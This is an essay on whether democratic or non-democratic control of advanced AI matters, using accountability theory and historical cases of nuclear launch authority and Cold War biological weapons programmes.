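# Democratic and non-democratic control of advanced AI, and the accountability of military and intelligence agencies

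## What the question is and what accountability means

A few technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, could kill millions of people or let whoever holds them overturn a political order. Many AI researchers would add artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. If someone has to control such a technology, does it matter whether that is a democracy, a dictatorship, or a secretive agency inside either?

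One common answer is that only accountable, democratic governments should control advanced AI. The usual reply is that a weapon is always held by a particular organisation, never by a democracy as a whole. That organisation is generally part of the security bureaucracy (a state's military, intelligence and internal security agencies), and it often works in secret, under one leader. If that is right, the citizens of a democracy may have little more say over the technology than the subjects of a dictatorship.

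Both claims are partly about facts, so real cases can be evidence for or against them. But people on each side tend to treat several different arguments as one, and they use the word "accountable" loosely.

### The argument for democratic control

Written out in full, the case for democratic control has four premises:

1. Rulers who need the support of many people to stay in office have reason to serve wide interests. Rulers who need only a few can pay off those few.
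2. Where people can criticise the government openly, errors come to light sooner.
3. Where people can remove a leader peacefully, they can correct that leader's mistakes.
4. The consent of the governed gives a government a right to hold power that force alone does not.

The conclusion is that if anyone must hold a very dangerous technology, it should be a democracy.

Selectorate theory formalizes the claim about rulers and their supporters. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets it out as a mathematical model that describes every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the smallest set of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago's *Institutions,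 Incentives, and Power* (2019) roughly identify these groups in different systems. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens and the coalition is a majority or plurality of voters. In a one-party state, they are the party's members and its central committee. In a junta, they are the officers and a critical group of generals and colonels.

The leader in the model has a fixed budget. She can spend it on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to chosen supporters, and she keeps whatever is left. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give each $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. The two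 options are worth the same to each supporter if she needs 50, and these results hold whether or not she is a good person.

The model also explains why supporters of a bad ruler stay loyal. In equilibrium, someone who defects to a challenger has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. Suppose a ruler depends on 100 people out of a party of 100,000. A defector then has a one in a thousand chance of keeping his privileges, so he will tolerate a great deal before defecting. Under simple majority rule the ratio is about one half, so leaders have to work harder to keep their supporters.

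In selectorate theory, national security is a public good. The safe handling of a weapon or a pathogen is presumably one too, since an accident would harm people inside and outside the coalition alike, so we should expect a ruler with a small coalition to neglect it more. However, the model covers only the residents of one country, and it gives no reason for a leader with a large coalition to spare foreigners, who are the usual targets of a state's most dangerous weapons. Defence spending, in the same theory, also brings private benefits to suppliers, and the size of those benefits depends on whether a government puts contracts out to public bid or gives them to cronies.

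The theory gives the premise a clear mechanism, but the evidence is contested. Some critics doubt that authoritarian states have institutional rules that determine who belongs to either group. Others attacked the statistical tests, and the scholars who developed the theory conceded part of that criticism but maintained that coalition size does predict what governments provide. A rival view of dictatorship is that a small inner circle restrains a ruler better than a large one, because large groups have trouble coordinating.

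In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio applied the point about open criticism to AI. He granted that dictators may act more quickly, but argued that without checks and balances they are likely to settle on one interpretation of events and hold it with unwarranted confidence. He compared this to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which keeps only the explanation that fits the data best. Democratic decision-making, he said, is closer to Bayesian inference, which weighs all the plausible explanations and combines them. He added that an authoritarian regime is likely to care more about keeping power than about anticipating harm to its own population or to humanity.

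This is an analogy, and Bengio offers no data on how different regimes have handled dangerous technologies. He also wants researchers to keep much of their work on defensive AI confidential, because published defences would help attackers, and he likens this to military research. But critics cannot catch errors in work they cannot see, so the premise about criticism is weakest for these confidential projects, which need criticism most.

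*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) modelled and tested how governments change over a leader's time in office. The longer a leader stayed, the fewer public goods and freedoms people had, and the larger the share of benefits that came as private rewards, such as opportunities for corruption. These effects were smaller than the effect of coalition size. The findings suggest that turnover matters in its own right, but they do not show that an election every four years would bring it soon enough, when advanced AI could do its damage within hours.

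Consent, by contrast, is a moral claim, so a dictatorship with a perfect safety record would not refute it. It has the same difficulty with foreigners as selectorate theory, because the people a weapon is used against never voted for the government that used it.

The premises about wide support and consent describe how a state picks its rulers. The premises about criticism and removal must also hold inside the agency that physically holds the weapon, the pathogen or the AI model. Someone outside the agency must be able to see what it does, and someone must be able to dismiss the people who run it. Intelligence directors and career officers do not stand for election, so a country can have fair elections and a government that most voters chose, and still have an agency that works in secret and keeps the same leaders whoever wins.

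Bengio does not think democratic ownership is enough. He warns that control of superhuman AI by a few individuals would contradict the principle of democracy, and that if one democracy held the most advanced systems and then broke down, all of humanity could be in danger. This is part of his case for spreading the work across several democracies.

### What accountability means

In everyday political talk, "accountability" can mean openness, integrity or good management. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), proposed a narrower definition that makes it possible to check whether an official or organisation is accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

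Take an intelligence agency (the actor) and a parliamentary committee that examines it (the forum). Such a committee is an oversight body, a term that also covers courts, inspectors general and commissions with a mandate to examine an agency. The relationship works in stages:

- The agency has to inform the committee of what it did. It must be under an obligation to do this, so a briefing that it gives when it feels like it does not count.
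- It has to justify its conduct, which is more than supplying data.
- The committee can question the agency, both about whether the information is adequate and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
- The committee passes judgement, favourable or not.
- The agency or its officials may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine or a prosecution, or informal, such as a ruined career.

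Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it, arguing that it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices can usually expose wrongdoing but cannot enforce a remedy, and they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible.

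This definition excludes some things that people often call accountability. Publishing documents is transparency, which helps, but no particular body has to examine them. Giving orders is control, and so is a rule that two officers must agree before either can fire a weapon, since the rule can work without anyone explaining their actions. Bovens uses "accountability" for scrutiny after the fact, though he notes that officials who expect scrutiny often adjust their behaviour in advance. Still, control beforehand matters more than judgement afterwards for a weapon that might leave no parliament to hold an inquiry.

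Bovens's definition allows the forum to be anyone, including a superior. A secret police chief who reports to a dictator every morning, answers his questions and can lose his post over the answers meets every condition. We therefore need to distinguish accountability to a ruler or ruling party from accountability to the public. A dictatorship may have a great deal of accountability to its ruler, but people who call for "accountable" control of a dangerous technology almost always mean accountability to the public.

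In a democracy, control and accountability are connected. Bovens describes representative government as a chain of delegation, in which voters hand power to representatives, who (in a parliamentary system) hand most of it to ministers, who hand much of it to civil servants and agencies. Each is accountable to those who gave it power. An intelligence agency therefore answers to the public mainly through its superiors. If it misleads its minister, or the minister misleads parliament, voters lack the facts they need to judge the agency. Courts and auditors can uncover the facts independently, if they have access to the agency.

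Large organisations pose another difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A decision may pass through so many people and committees that no outsider can tell who was responsible for it. A forum can punish the organisation as a whole, blame the person at the top, or try to work out what each individual did. Bovens considers the last option the fairest, but it demands the most information, which makes it especially hard to apply to a secret programme. He also accepts that overly rigorous control can turn agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies.

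### Four types of regime

"Democracy" and "dictatorship" are too coarse for comparing cases. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, which is based at the University of Gothenburg and collects expert ratings of countries, uses four types of governance regime. A governance regime is the set of rules that decide who holds power in a state and how others can remove them. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) defines the four types as follows.

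| Regime type | Elections | Limits on the government |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | None for the chief executive or the legislature, or none with real competition | Rulers do not answer to citizens |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections exist, but irregularities or restrictions on opponents undermine them | Rulers largely escape accountability at the ballot box |
| Electoral democracy | Free, fair and multiparty, with freedom of expression and association | Voters can remove rulers, but the rule of law or other liberal protections fall short |
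| Liberal democracy | As in an electoral democracy | Legislature and courts effectively oversee the executive, and the law protects individual liberties |

Most countries hold multiparty elections on paper, so the classification depends on how experts rate the elections and freedoms that people have in practice. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with only 7% of the world's people living in a liberal democracy.

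For dangerous technologies, the step from electoral to liberal democracy may matter as much as the step from autocracy to democracy, because liberal democracy adds effective oversight of the executive, which most security agencies belong to. But the term "liberal democracy" describes a state as a whole, and such a state can still contain an agency that escapes oversight almost entirely.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

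Definitions of AGI vary. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, thinks of it as the level at which an AI is at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Since late September 2026, however, US official documents have used "superintelligence" for AI in general.

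A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Bengio describes how AI might produce one. An AI that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once, possibly all inside a single company. The copies would speed up research on still better AI, and the move from AGI to superintelligence might take only months. A developer's small lead could then become enormous. Whether this would happen is uncertain and depends partly on how quickly rivals could copy or steal the results. If it did happen, there might be no outside power left to check whoever was in charge. Bengio argues that even if researchers learned how to control such a system, the world would lack the political institutions to stop a person, company or government from abusing it.

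Governments are already dealing with the question of who controls AI. In 2026 the Pentagon has been in dispute with Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and the US government now has an AI task force under its intelligence chief. The political system around these agencies is also changing. For the first time in over 50 years, Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy.

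### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare a missile force, a pathogen laboratory, an intelligence service and an AI project.

1. Who can authorise use? This is a question about control beforehand. The fewer people who have to agree, the closer the arrangement comes to concentrated control, in which one person or a small group can direct a powerful technology without needing others' consent.
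2. Who can find out? An oversight body that learns of a programme from a newspaper is in a very different position from one with a legal right to the files.
3. Who can stop or punish it? The answer may be a court, a legislature that controls the budget, or only the ruler who gave the order.
4. What happened when control failed? Formal rules are poor evidence of how an agency behaves under pressure, so the record of failures deserves the most weight: how long it took outsiders to learn the truth, whether anyone lost office or went to prison, and whether the agency changed its conduct afterwards.

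## Who can order the use of nuclear weapons

Democracies and dictatorships have both held nuclear weapons since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. No other very dangerous technology offers such a long record for checking the premises about wide support, open criticism, removal and consent. If those premises apply to weapons as well as to governments, a democracy should need more people to agree than a dictatorship would before it uses a bomb, and its public should restrain its leaders.

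### How a US launch order works

The US president alone can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for the US Congress, traces this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. An order would go through these steps:

1. If warning systems pick up an attack, or something that might be one, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US officer) and other military leaders. They describe the threat and the options. The president can also start the process when no attack is under way.
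2. The president chooses a response. A military aide who is always close by carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. If there is time, the president can ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the long-range nuclear forces, to prepare a different plan.
3. The president proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes unique to him, reportedly kept on a card called the "biscuit".
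4. The president sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and STRATCOM carries it out. The network behind these steps has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

No one besides the president has to consent at any step. The codes are used to verify who is giving the order, not to check whether it is wise or lawful. Two officers in a missile crew must act together to launch, but neither has a right to review the president's decision. That rule protects against a rogue crew. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in a 2021 memorandum that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but outside the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed.

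The one legal limit is the law of armed conflict, which requires an attack to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Officers have a duty to follow only lawful orders, so in principle they could refuse an unlawful one. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

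The system is built this way because missile flight times are short. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Detection, communication and launch would take up some of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. This is dangerous because the information might be wrong. In November 1979, for example, data from a training exercise made screens at the US air defence command show a large Soviet attack.

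### Civilian control and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Presidential control began as a restraint on the military. In July 1945 the US Army Air Forces had orders to drop atomic bombs on Japan as they became available. After the second bomb, on Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express authority.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made civilian control permanent by transferring the bomb programme from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the fissile material, and the armed forces could receive weapons only if the president directed it. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. In 1948 Truman refused to let the military hold the bombs, but during the 1950s Eisenhower moved most of them into military hands. Civilian control then rested on the rule that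 only the president could order their use.

Civilian control, which people often equate with democratic control, means only that soldiers take orders from someone who is not a soldier. A dictator can meet that condition, and the leaders of the Soviet Communist Party controlled their generals very tightly. Democratic control also requires that voters or their representatives have some say and can learn enough to judge what officials did. The 1946 Act gave Congress a role in overseeing the programme but not in deciding whether to use a bomb. It also created a special category of secrecy for nuclear information, which made it harder for the public to find out what the commission was doing. The joint committee was a forum, in Bovens's sense, for holding the commission to account, but there was no such forum for the president's decision to launch.

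### Guardians, consent and the shortage of time

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), asked whether citizens could control such complicated decisions at all. He took seriously the oldest rival to democracy, the view, familiar from Plato, that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue ought to rule. Dahl called this guardianship. Nuclear strategy seems to be a good case for it, since few voters know much about warning systems or missile accuracy. Dahl thought the United States had in practice drifted into guardianship on nuclear weapons without its citizens ever choosing it.

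Dahl nevertheless rejected the argument for leaving these decisions to expert guardians. Whether to threaten one city in order to protect another is a moral question, and physicists and generals have no special competence in it. Even the factual questions go beyond what experts know, because nobody has observed a war between two states that both used nuclear weapons. A patient who leaves an operation to a surgeon still decides whether to have it and can find another surgeon. Dahl worried that citizens had given up this final say over nuclear weapons.

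The launch procedure only partly fits his description. Experts write the war plans, but a politician chooses among them, and that politician may have thought about the subject for only a few hours in total. Because the public has no part in the decision, this arrangement has some of the drawbacks of guardianship, but it lacks the supposed benefit of expert judgement.

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry made a more radical argument. She holds that under the US Constitution, Congress had to declare war and then a large part of the population had to agree to fight it. A leader needs many soldiers for a conventional war, and they can object, desert or refuse, but a nuclear war takes only a few crews. Scarry argues that nuclear weapons therefore remove the people's consent to war, however good the leader, and that a country must give up either the weapons or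 democracy. She cites President Nixon's remark in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead.

Her account probably overstates how strong the older checks on war were. Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have fought several large wars since, some with conscripts who had little choice. But these presidents still needed Congress to fund the wars each year, and public opposition helped end the Vietnam War. A nuclear strike would be over before Congress or the public could apply such pressure.

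The usual reply to both Dahl and Scarry is that deliberation is impossible when missiles are minutes away. This is hard to dispute when an attack is already under way, and the Congressional Research Service reports that participants in the US debate agree the president could not consult Congress then. Some critics want to remove the time pressure by giving up the option of launching before enemy warheads land, since submarines would probably survive to retaliate later. Defenders of the option answer that presidents can already choose to wait, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence.

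The reply is much weaker when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has never promised not to do so, and in many such cases the president would have days or weeks to decide. One can still object that a vote in Congress would warn the enemy, or that allies rely on a credible threat of first use. These are reasons to prefer secrecy and speed, but they don't show that consultation is impossible.

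### Attempts in Congress to restrict first use

Reformers in Congress have therefore concentrated on first use. Senator Edward Markey and six colleagues introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* in the US Senate on January 22, 2025. It would ban federal spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The bill counts a strike as first use if the president has not confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States, its territories or its allies.

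The bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee on the day Markey introduced it. As of June 2026, Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, listed no further action. An earlier version dates from 2016, when Barack Obama was president. The Council for a Livable World (2017), an arms control group, cited this to show that the bill was not aimed at one person. Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced it in 2017 and, according to Senator Markey's office (2023), again in April 2023.

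The Congressional Research Service lists other bills before the current Congress. One pair would make it US policy never to use nuclear weapons first. A more modest House bill would only require the secretary of defence to tell Congress in advance of any nuclear strike the president ordered without a congressional declaration of war. None has become law, so after ten years of attempts the president's authority is unchanged.

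UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports a survey of 750 veterans and serving troops in June 2025, during Israeli and then US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Only 32% wanted the president to keep sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and support fell by 10 percentage points over the two weeks of the survey. Among those who favoured restrictions, 44% wanted a second authority to approve any use. Respondents were also split on whether they would take part in a nuclear attack on a city if ordered to, with 44% saying they would and 42% saying they would refuse.

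Even if Markey's bill passed, it is unclear how well it would work. Lawyers disagree about how far Congress may limit a commander in chief. If a president ignored the law, officers would have only minutes to decide whether the order was illegal.

### The Soviet briefcase and the coup of August 1991

On paper, the Soviet Union spread control among more people than the United States did. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes a system with three terminals, one each for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff (the head of the armed forces' central command). The president's portable terminal, code-named Cheget, was the Soviet counterpart of the football. Technical barriers were supposed to prevent any one part of the leadership from launching a missile alone. But all three belonged to the same small leadership, and neither parliament nor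 a court had any part in the procedure.

In August 1991 a group of senior officials tried to take power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. Tsypkin translated the evidence that Russian prosecutors later gathered from the officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase. They worked in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his residence. At 16:32 on August 18, all their lines went dead except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, which stopped answering soon after 17:00. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the officer in charge that communications would stay off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it.

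In Moscow, the colonel responsible for the president's terminal got no explanation until the next morning, when he heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. By then the radio had announced that an Emergency Committee was running the country. In fact the KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the president's telephones as well as his guards, and had cut him off. On the afternoon of August 19 the officers left Foros with the terminal, its memory erased, flew to Moscow and handed it to the General Staff.

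Accounts conflict about who could have launched Soviet missiles over the next two days. The colonel testified that nobody could command the nuclear forces without the president's terminal. But the head of the commission that supervised the Soviet arms industry said that the General Staff could have launched a retaliatory strike without the president, and Tsypkin accepts this. The plotters' nominal leader, Vice President Gennady Yanaev, would have been entitled to a backup briefcase if Gorbachev had died or left office, but there is no evidence that he got one.

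The defence minister backed the coup and had a briefcase of his own. Tsypkin counts Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff, as another supporter, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction saying that this had not been established. According to sources Tsypkin considers well informed, the heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed among themselves to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces, and operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases. The US senator Sam Nunn discussed the episode with Gorbachev on September 2 and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

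So the barriers against a launch seem to have held even though the president lost control of the weapons. The judgement of a few commanders protected the weapons, and Tsypkin thinks that self-interest shaped it. They could not tell who would win, and they feared the revenge of Gorbachev or of Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who was leading the resistance. Democracy made an indirect difference, because Yeltsin's election had created a rival centre of power that gave officers a reason to hesitate. Without this rival, the commanders might have obeyed the plotters.

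The coup collapsed within three days. Police arrested its leaders, but an amnesty from Russia's parliament in 1994 ended almost all the cases. Yeltsin broke up the KGB, and Vladimir Putin later kept its main successor from controlling the leadership's bodyguards and telephones. As far as Tsypkin knew in 2004, neither man had changed the nuclear command system itself. These reforms make it harder to isolate a Russian president, but they don't make him more accountable.

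### Always, never, and the habits of military organisations

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the engineering problem behind both systems in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want their weapons always to work when they give a proper order, and never to go off otherwise. He called this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help with one goal hurt the other. A coded lock stops a rogue officer, but it may also stop a loyal one if an attack has killed the people who know the code. Giving commanders advance permission to fire solves that problem but increases the number of people who could start a war.

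US presidents have taken both "always" measures, meant to ensure that nuclear weapons can be used when needed, and "never" measures, meant to prevent unauthorized use. In the late 1950s Eisenhower secretly gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, for instance if an attack had cut the commanders off from Washington. In the 1960s the government began to fit weapons with coded locks. The Soviet General Staff's ability to retaliate without Gorbachev was also an "always" measure, and it made it possible to bypass him in August 1991.

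Feaver's "never" covers accidents and unauthorised use. A reckless order from the legitimate president is authorised, so a system could satisfy both "always" and "never" perfectly and still carry it out. Requiring a second person's consent would address that danger but somewhat weaken "always", since an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing either person. A country that has not been attacked can wait for the second person's consent, which is another reason to treat first use separately.

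Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives reason to worry about the organisations that hold the weapons as well. Sagan went through US military records and found many near-accidents that the public had never heard about. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer had to drive onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them from taking off.

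Sagan argued in a 1994 article, *The Perils of Proliferation*, that such failures come from the ordinary habits of large military organisations, which follow fixed routines, protect their own interests and hide mistakes. He also thought officers were more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war. Some senior American officers favoured one against the Soviet Union in the early Cold War, but civilian leaders rejected it. On this argument, a state whose military runs the arsenal without civilian checks would be expected to manage it worse. Kenneth Waltz, his main opponent in this debate, replied that the prospect of nuclear retaliation makes any government careful, whether military or civilian.

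The near-accidents are good evidence that military organisations make dangerous mistakes, but weaker evidence that civilian control prevents those mistakes, because they happened in a country with civilian control. They also cannot show that democracies do better. Historians know about the American cases largely because the US government eventually released the files, and the record for the Soviet Union and China is much thinner. Even in the US, citizens learned of the errors thirty years later, too late to correct them.

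### Which regimes seek the bomb

Regime type could also affect which states try to get nuclear weapons. For years, most statistical studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to try.

Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, argued that these studies had grouped regimes in the wrong way. They distinguished personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the state and neither the party nor the army has much independent power. They reasoned that such a leader has an unusually strong motive to seek nuclear weapons. He fears foreign intervention, but a strong conventional army could overthrow him, while nuclear scientists are unlikely to do so. Few people around him can object to the cost.

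An earlier draft, Way and Weeks's *Making it Personal* (2012), covers 1946 to 2009 and measures personalism up to 1999 with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces. Because scholars disagree about when some nuclear programmes began, Way and Weeks ran the analysis on two sets of dates. With one set, personalist regimes were pursuing the bomb in 5.4% of the years they existed, compared with 2.7% for other regimes. With the other set, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. In models that adjusted for the number of neighbouring states, military resources and income, the odds of pursuing the bomb were about five to six times higher for personalist regimes.

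Counting years gives more weight to long programmes such as Libya's, which tried and failed to build a bomb for over three decades. Way and Weeks therefore also tested which regimes were more likely to start a programme. In one version of this test, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as others to start one in a given year. But only 15 to 17 programmes began in the whole period, and some of these results were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

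A leader's personal history may also explain the pursuit of nuclear weapons. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2015) reports a study in which leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion were five times more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than similar leaders who had not. Many former rebels become personalist dictators, so it is hard to tell whether the person or the institutions matter more. Leaders who pursue nuclear weapons also don't always acquire them. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, points to the damage that personalist rulers do to the state institutions a bomb programme depends on.

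This is still the best statistical evidence that regime type matters for nuclear weapons, and it fits selectorate theory fairly well, since a personalist ruler depends on very few supporters. But party dictatorships and juntas also pursued the bomb less often than personalist rulers did, apparently because other people in the regime could say no, so the evidence does not show that democracies are especially restrained.

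### Would the public hold a leader back?

The premise about wide support assumes that voters would object to a terrible use of a weapon. Sagan and Valentino tested this in a July 2015 survey experiment, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) summarises the president's options as invading, which would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers, or bombing a major Iranian city to end the war. Each respondent read about either a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

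Respondents preferred either of the attacks that would kill 100,000 people to the invasion, but did not prefer the attack that would kill 2 million. Yet about 60% said they would approve of even that attack if the president ordered it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that this was the study's most shocking result. In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader remain as a spiritual figure without political power. Given that option, 41.1% chose the deal, and 40.3% still chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people.

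*The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020), however, repeated one of the key questions with variations and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. According to UMass Amherst, over 80% of respondents agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack, and those first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve the strike. In another poll reported by UMass Amherst, 83% of Americans said that a nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal.

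Both sets of results can be right if people hold a principle in general but drop it when American soldiers are at risk. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. They gave 2,957 American adults versions of the Iran scenario with expected US deaths ranging from 100 to 40,000, and one that mentioned no deaths. People who were otherwise against nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as expected US deaths rose. Support for a strike was significant even at 100 expected deaths, and was lower when the scenario did not mention troop losses.

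These questions were hypothetical, and respondents had only a short news story to go on. But a president deciding on a strike would have little more to judge public opinion by. The one real case for comparison is the bombing of Japan. In a November 1945 poll that Preble cites, only 4.5% of Americans opposed using the atomic bombs, and 22.7% wished that Truman had dropped many more before Japan could surrender. On this evidence, a president who needed a majority of voters would have little to fear from them for using nuclear weapons against a hated enemy in wartime. Selectorate theory would predict this, since foreign victims are outside the electorate.

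### What regime type explains

Whether a country has a personalist ruler helps explain whether it seeks nuclear weapons, but regime type explains very little about who can order their use. An American president needs nobody's consent, while a Soviet leader at least shared the command system with two other officials. Short warning times, and the fear that an enemy will kill the leadership first, probably push every government to give the decision to very few people.

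Democracy does let outsiders find out how the system works. Senators can question a STRATCOM commander in public, and anyone can read how a launch order is transmitted. This information often comes out late. Eisenhower's delegation of authority, for example, became public only in the 1990s. Congress can also change the rules, which no Soviet parliament could do in practice, but it has not limited a president's authority to strike first.

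Removing a dangerous leader in time is even harder, because elections and impeachment take months or years and a launch takes minutes. In August 1974, as Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on any nuclear order from the president. Schlesinger, an appointed official, had no legal power to veto an elected president's order, and the public learned of his instruction only afterwards. The Soviet commanders in 1991 did much the same to the men who had seized power in Moscow. In both countries, the check on leaders who could not be trusted came from unelected members of the security bureaucracy.

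## Biological weapons programmes in the Soviet Union, the United States and South Africa

The United States and the Soviet Union both left the use of nuclear weapons to a few people, but they took opposite courses on biological weapons, which are used to spread disease. In November 1969 the US government announced that it was giving up its programme. About two years later the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own, shortly before signing a treaty that banned such weapons. This contrast supports democratic control less strongly than it first appears to, because the American programme had run in secret for about a quarter of a century, and South Africa, which held elections but excluded most of its people from them, built its own programme in the 1980s.

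### The American programme and its end in 1969

President Roosevelt approved the American programme during the Second World War. By the late 1960s, the Army Chemical Corps was running a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). Congress funded all of this, but the public knew little about it.

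The military also used members of the public as test subjects without asking them or telling them, even afterwards. To learn how an attack would spread through a city, it released bacteria that it believed to be harmless. A navy ship sprayed them towards San Francisco in September 1950, and army staff released them in the New York subway in 1966. Newspapers uncovered the tests in 1976, and the next year the army told a Senate subcommittee that it had carried out 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969, some of them in cities. The family of a man who had died of an infection in a San Francisco hospital soon after the 1950 test sued the government and lost. Whether the test caused his death is disputed, but the courts also held that the law protected the government from lawsuits over this kind of policy decision.

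President Nixon ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons in May 1969, amid public controversy over both. The year before, a nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, collected views from the military, the State Department and the president's science advisers. Outsiders contributed too, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. Meselson argued for giving up biological weapons. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision* lists among the key documents a paper on the 1925 treaty against gas and germ warfare that circulated privately in September 1969. Nixon announced his decision on November 25.

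Historians disagree about why Nixon renounced biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book by Ed Regis, rejects his suggestion that the sheep deaths were an important factor, because a chemical weapon caused them. The review finds it more plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon that poorer countries could use to offset the American nuclear arsenal. On this view, the United States had little to gain from showing other countries how well such weapons worked. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes. The strategic argument probably mattered most to the planners, but the sheep deaths helped to make secret testing a political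 problem, and Nixon considered chemical and biological weapons in the same policy review.

President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme without a vote in Congress, much as a president could order a nuclear strike without one. A later president could have reversed his decision until the United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. That year a Senate investigation found that a CIA official had kept a small stock of toxins that Nixon's policy required the agency to destroy.

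### The Soviet expansion

After Nixon's announcement, Britain pressed for a treaty against biological weapons, and the Soviet Union agreed to the idea in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the American and Soviet negotiators had removed two provisions from the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. A government could therefore sign the treaty and break it with little risk that inspectors would find out.

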